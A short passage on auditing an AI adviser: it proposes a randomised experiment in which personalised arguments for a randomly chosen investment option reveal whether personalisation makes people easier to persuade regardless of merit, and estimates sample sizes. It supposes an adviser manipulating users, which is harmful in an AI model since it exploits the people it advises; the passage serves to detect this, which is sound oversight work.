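Many questions have no answer that experts could mark as right, such as which of three similar companies to invest in. For these, an auditor could borrow the design of the stock experiment. The adviser would argue for a randomly chosen option to volunteers, with personalisation for only half of them. Because the option is chosen at random, personalisation can't be helping people find what suits them. If it still raises acceptance, it is making people easier to persuade regardless of the option's merits.

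An auditor would need about 65 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the stock experiment. If personalisation raised acceptance only from 35 to 40 per cent, the auditor would need about 1,500 per group. A large company could run that test in a day, but an outside auditor would need access to the company's system and to the rules it uses to decide what each customer sees.
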